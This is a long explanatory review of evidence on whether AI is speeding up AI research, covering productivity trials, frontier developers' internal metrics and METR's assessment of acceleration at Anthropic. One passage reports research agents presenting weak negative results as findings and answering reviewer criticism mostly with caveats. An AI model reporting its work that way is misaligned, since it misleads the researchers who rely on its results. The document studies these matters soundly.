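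The switch to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and other changes bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total could be as low as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

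This result counts against a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have come from a few ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more compute. That is another reason to lower estimates of r from that period if compute stops growing. However, the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the figure of 352 relies on extending a trend far beyond the experiments. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

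Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but say that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A laboratory with a fixed supply of compute would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has tested how much such a search would achieve.

There is better evidence that discovery itself can require little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations in the pretraining of two prominent open models and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to perform the same mathematics. However, the total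 compute behind each innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett could not count failed experiments or later tests at larger scale.

The Transformer shows how these results fit together. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, but its largest benefits came years later, in far bigger training runs. An automated laboratory might find the next such method quickly, and because it would start with a frontier company's compute, it could gain much of the benefit at once. Any further benefit that depends on scale would come only once it had more chips.

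### Work that stays slow

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project instantaneous, while the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 20, so speeding up that 80% can make the project at most five times faster. If AI does the 80% ten times faster instead of instantly, the project is only about 3.6 times faster. The limit rises to 20 times if AI can speed up 95% of the work, and to 100 times if it can speed up 99%.

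The hard part of the work may be mundane. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, AI may write nearly all of a company's code long before it can negotiate access to a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The same limit applies within the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process starts with half of the cost, then even eliminating the cost of one only halves the total. Growth would speed up, then stall until AI also started to improve the other process.

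Optimists about automation reply that the slow share will shrink. In the example above, each time the remaining share halves, the limit doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which every 1% rise in the level of AI technology removes a fixed percentage of the tasks that only people can do. That share never reaches zero, so people are always needed, but the limit they impose can keep rising. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the previous objections.

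Toner and colleagues likewise warn, in a passage quoted by the Hindustan Times, that faster progress may mean "those bottlenecks are soon overcome". This would follow if the remaining tasks yielded to the same kind of progress as the earlier ones, but they may not if they remain because they are different in kind. But people have been poor at predicting which tasks those are. Designing algorithms looked like one of the jobs safer from automation until May 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found better ways to multiply matrices and cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%.

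### New ideas

Sceptics most often expect conceptual work to stay human. On Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, a critic of fast forecasts objects that research could accelerate at the predicted rates only if nothing but compute efficiency and the difficulty of implementation held it back. A reader replies that the forecasts assume AI systems that beat people at the whole job, including choosing ideas. The same reader expects superhuman programming alone to speed up AI research only about threefold.

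The Transformer, a single design change, accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale. This supports the sceptical view, because a system that could only tune and recombine known methods might miss the largest source of progress.

Results from 2026 give the sceptics some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 submissions from 18 models by originality. None of the submissions contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The models also judged results less carefully than the experts did. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one of the newest models rarely repeated an experiment.

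The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a component structurally. A 40-hour contest on one chip is too short to test whether AI can produce the next Transformer, but it does show that models can match or beat experts at ordinary research, which makes up most of the work. Models also began to change components structurally more often during 2026, after very rarely doing so before. The claim that language models cannot make conceptual advances in AI research therefore remains unproven, though little direct evidence supports forecasts that rely on them doing so soon.

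### Calendar time and data

Some work has to happen in order. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment before designing the next, and adding more researchers cannot make that experiment finish sooner. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises the standard model because it ignores this constraint and so allows software to improve almost instantly if there are enough researchers.

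The final training run is the clearest case. If a new model takes twelve months to develop, including three for the final run, developers could produce at most four generations a year even if everything else were instantaneous. They can shorten the run, as described earlier, and can also save time through better judgement. The multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured shows how much faster a researcher works on the same hardware, so a researcher with a multiplier of 2 reaches a given result in half the hours.

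Data is a less predictable limit. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, a thousand more AI researchers would help only as far as they could obtain or create better data. Filtering pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain. The exercises used in later training are easier to expand, and AI systems can help write them, especially in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

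Developers may have to wait for real-world evidence on skills that cannot be checked quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a near-term acceleration more likely in narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, than in all abilities at once. AI could then rapidly get better at improving its own code while making only ordinary progress at running a ministry or planning a campaign. This gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data for other skills.

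## How much AI speeds up individual researchers and research tasks

Programming takes up much of an AI researcher's time, and AI became good at it early. Most tests of the first premise, that AI already speeds up AI research, therefore study programmers. The quantity that matters is labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human researchers' work. A researcher who uses AI to finish a day's work in half a day has an uplift of 2.

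Few studies directly measure how much AI speeds up researchers. Most measure the time a single task takes, the amount of code people produce or the share of work AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mainly from tests of what models can do, may not reflect how far laboratories have automated their work.

### Randomised trials

The strongest studies randomly assign who may use AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial, run with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024. AI cut the time they needed for a complex task typical of a large company by about 21%, although the confidence interval was wide.

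METR then ran a trial on developers' own work and got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer than those without, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

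The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the study used models from early 2025 and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because several figures below depend on people's impressions of their own work.

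METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) called these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

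Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial finds no effect, although AI has cut the total time by a quarter. METR therefore considers its raw figures a likely lower bound on the speedup. It has also lost confidence in the hours recorded by people who run several AI agents at once, because they often work on something else while an agent finishes. METR believes that AI sped up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

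### From code to finished software

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by observing people who choose when to use AI, though they then lose random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

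The company roughly met its goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. But some of the rise could have come from changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

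The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

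Because the company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged their use, He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain METR's first result, because the projects in that trial were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

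A merged change is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is built. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for a developer who adopts each type of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

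| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from AI shrinks at every step towards something that people can use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch had not.

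They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks at the later stages, such as review, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. In the production function described earlier, that makes the two strong complements. The evidence is incomplete because a count of releases ignores how much each contains, and the data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is much of what a frontier developer writes. Even so, the first row of the table shows how misleading a count of lines of code can be.

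### What the frontier developers report

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share depends on which code is counted, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams, the company-wide average was probably nearer 50%, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

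*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source code repositories for AI research and finds signs of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share is probably higher, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving any sign of it.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how much faster people work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, according to the company's own labels, yet the estimated gain was a factor of 1.46. The share can approach 100% while the gain stays modest if people spend longer specifying and checking the code.

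Anthropic also tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. The comparison with people covers at most eight hours of human work, and someone with a week might get much further.

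In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that the figure is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It adds that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought it through probably believe the figure is closer to 1.5 than to 4.

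Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR objected that the survey was small, its questions were poorly framed and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also said the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

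Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is based on work records rather than staff impressions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal documents to rate its research on the six-level Epoch AI scale described earlier. By this measure, the share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was either led by Claude or one level below, where Claude does large parts under close direction.

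This is a rapid change in who does the work, but the index does not measure how much faster the work gets done. The share it measures can also rise because AI takes on jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the estimate does not represent time saved.

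OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern, described earlier, also rests on its own measurements. It reports that people stepped in during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, but this figure doesn't show how often tasks failed or whether people made brief corrections or had to rescue the work. In July 2026 the company had claimed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and safety does not mention this.

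Raj reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, which may provide an independent check. Until that happens, evidence from inside the companies will depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

### From eight times the code to a labour uplift

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the labour uplift from this increase.

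Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. He also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. In the Cobb-Douglas case, they keep spending half their time on code. If they produce eight times as much code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

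He then lets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, vary. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, U the labour uplift and M the rise in code output. Then

U = (½ s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)

With M fixed at 8, each value of σ implies a coding speed, a share of time spent on code and an uplift. The first row of the table uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated.

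| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend the time they save on other work, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so many lines. If the two are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up can explain the extra code.

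Kwa rules out low values of σ because they would imply that AI makes coding hundreds of times faster, or that Anthropic's researchers spend only 1.5% of their time coding, and nobody believes either. A sceptic could argue that if σ is about 0.25 and AI makes coding eight times faster, code output should rise less than threefold. The rest of the eightfold rise in output would have to be code that is padded or hardly worth writing. However, the estimate of 0.25 comes from successive stages of public software projects and may not apply to a single researcher's work.

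Some evidence suggests that AI-written code is padded. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, and taking the square root gives an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush, a co-author of that trial, considers even this estimate too confident. He argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold. The same formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess.

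Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and notes that any help with other tasks would raise it. Others at METR disagree. His calculation can't settle the disagreement because the value of the extra code is unknown, though Anthropic could estimate it from its own records. A range of about 1.5 to 2.5 fits this evidence better than the staff's figure of 4 or the raw figure of 8. Research overall would speed up by less than that, because it also needs compute.

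### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which tracks what a model can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

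A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't mean it can take over 12 hours of a researcher's work. A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that a model will speed people up. Many developers in METR's first trial had Sonnet 3.7, whose horizon was nearly as long as their average task, and AI still slowed them down. They were working in code they knew well, under strict standards that are hard to test automatically.

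The newest values are also unreliable because the latest models complete almost all the tasks, so their estimates depend on a handful of long ones. Adding or removing a few of those could shift an estimate by hours. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure.

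### Whole research projects

Research also requires judgement about what to try next. Anthropic selected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had chosen badly and set off on a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

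Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could start with a research question and produce a finished paper. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for chips. It also had full access to the web, but could not look up the answer because the original findings were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

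The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the study team rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. As instructed, they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which caught many of the flaws that the study team later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model credit unspent, and both papers broke the conference's length rules.

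Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that a machine had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But whether a paper meets a page limit does not depend on a reviewer's taste, and a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all of the same failures.

AI-written papers have done better under anonymous review. One passed the threshold for acceptance at a conference workshop in 2025, and the developers of another system reported that a main conference had accepted its paper, which people had helped prepare. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and anonymous review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted.

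In the Anthropic project described earlier, in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers, a scoring rule let the agents try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. The agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. This difference may explain why the two rejections seem to conflict with the Anthropic result.

That is a serious obstacle to full automation, but a smaller one to speeding up human researchers. A researcher who checked the agents' work after the first ten hours could have told them to find better data or return to the harder question, and the agents would still have done the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this kind of supervision, which is closer to how frontier developers work.

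## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

The loop can compound only if faster work by researchers produces better models sooner. Overall acceleration measures this as the factor by which model capabilities improve faster than in some earlier period. It should be smaller than the labour uplift, because progress also depends on compute.

### Measuring the pace of progress

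Researchers track progress with a capabilities index, which combines each model's scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single number. The best-known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. When progress is steady, the best score rises by roughly the same number of points each year, so a larger yearly rise indicates that progress has sped up.

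AI progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence that three had accelerated, including its own index. The change seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores made a one-off jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models.

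In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so well on METR's time-horizon tasks that one forecaster worried it had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index, citing a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. A sceptic could fairly say from public evidence that AI was doing far more of the research while models improved no faster than before.

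### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence against that view comes from Anthropic's internal records. The company invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR studied scores for unreleased models, records of compute and headcount, measures of training efficiency and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

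METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's scores rose about as much in one year as they had in the previous two.

The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a factor of 1.7, and METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looks only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos,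 and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models don't fit this pattern.

METR's staff then judged, from everything they had seen, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

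The team had not expected to find much acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and so much past progress came from growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of the returns to research appeared earlier, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that he now says he was seriously wrong. The finding is a little more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

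### How firm the twofold figure is

METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure near two. But Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its speed should fade now that it has caught up. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, in which case their past scores make a poor baseline. The available evidence doesn't settle which is right. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 as one reason the estimate could be too high.

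The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the rest of the trend line rises only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than its earlier trend doesn't fully rule this out, because a company on a steady long-run trend can still spend unusually heavily on one model. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says that the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

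The index also mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR observes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

Some acceleration remains after each of these corrections, but its size is much less certain. In a year, a company moving at 1.4 times its old pace gains less than five extra months of progress, while one moving at twice its old pace gains twelve. Readers who have not seen the redacted material have good reason to put more weight on the lower half of METR's range than METR does.

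### The case that AI is the cause

The public part of METR's causal argument consists largely of ruling out other causes. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted so long.

METR also had direct evidence of AI's contribution from researchers, who said it had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One described finding promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked. AI still contributed mostly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that its fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

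In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR's own first trial is another reason for caution, since programmers in it felt faster while AI slowed them down.

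The timing also seems to fit AI being the cause. The steeper line starts around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. If so, the start date is weak evidence that AI was responsible.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. The public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

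The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenged this figure in detail on 28 November in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up. He had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him. His new objection concerns the compute used for experiments, as distinct from the final training run. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them.

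Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute raised to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress and compute for 45%. If the two inputs together explain 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution as labour explains about 44% of it. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50% and says that the result does not depend on this formula.

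His argument is based on what a sensible company would do, not on Anthropic's records of what it did. METR saw some of those records and may have accounted for research compute in the part that Anthropic removed from the public version. That version says only that an acceleration in *training* compute was not the cause. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

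If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, it is still fair to credit AI with the acceleration. But the role of the chips matters for the future, because if the acceleration needs research compute to grow in step with AI labour, it will slow when growth in the chip supply slows. Governments could then also slow it by limiting research compute, a policy that Tadepalli thinks his result favours.

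### What a doubling would demand of researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the twofold acceleration the labour uplift needed to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She begins with the difference between better models and better algorithms. Training compute and algorithmic progress both contribute to effective compute, and their growth rates add together. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra speed. Suppose algorithms used to provide a share f of total progress. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

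1 + 1/f

This gives 3 if algorithms used to provide half of all progress and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 for a full doubling, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the true acceleration may be smaller and AI may not have caused all of it. The result depends most on the assumed value of f. If algorithms had provided only a quarter of past progress, their pace would have to rise fivefold.

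Cotra then asks how much more labour it takes to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas form described earlier, and that AI adds only labour. Labour must then grow by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up. This result is sensitive to how well labour can replace experiments, as the table shows. Every row except the last assumes that compute for experiments stays on its old trend.

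| Assumption about labour and compute for experiments | Labour needed for twice the algorithmic progress | Labour needed for three times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal weights, weak complements (σ = 0.83) | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| Equal weights, strong complements (σ = 0.5) | impossible | impossible |
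| Compute for experiments grows as much as labour | 2 times | 3 times |

If METR is right about the doubling, the row for strong complements can be correct only if Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments. Unless faster growth in research compute caused much of the doubling, the November evidence therefore weakens the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks, which is that extra AI labour achieves almost nothing.

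In the last step, Cotra's estimate of the uplift from AI rises from between 4 and 9 times at the outset to perhaps 10 times today. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Growth in hiring and compute was enough to offset this at the old pace but is not enough at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the speed constant. Cotra stresses that the figure of 10 is very uncertain.

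The labour requirement depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been making a difference. If, as Greenblatt estimates, the old pace needed labour to grow 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, then in Cotra's model six months at twice the old algorithmic pace would raise the requirement from 4 times to about 10. Six months at three times the old pace would raise it from 9 times to almost 60. A 60-fold uplift is far greater than any the staff report, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong near the top of the range.

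Cotra asks readers to picture an uplift of 10 as one researcher doing everything ten times as fast, which would achieve more than a team of ten because team members have to coordinate. She notes that her figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but both numbers are too uncertain for one to confirm the other. Kwa (2026) derived a much lower estimate, about 2.5, from Anthropic's code output. That estimate applies to an earlier quarter, before the newest internal models, and counts only help with coding. Even so, a rise from 2.5 to 10 within a few months would be extraordinary.

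The figures are easier to reconcile if research compute grew as much as labour, as in the last row of the table. An uplift of 2 to 3 would then be enough at the outset, which is close to Kwa's estimate. This supports Tadepalli's reading, though only Anthropic's compute records could confirm it. If correct, that reading would also weaken Cotra's further extrapolation towards superintelligence, which assumes that AI labour is causing nearly all of the speed-up.

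### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that the report had been redacted. METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to combine the evidence that both groups had seen.

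Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

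This defence is reasonable for the details of a training method but less convincing for summary figures, such as how much faster research compute grew. Those could be used to test METR's 80% without revealing how to repeat the result. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete real tasks inside the companies.

Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a price range that would value the company at up to $1.02 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. An independent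 finding that Claude had doubled the company's pace could therefore attract investors.

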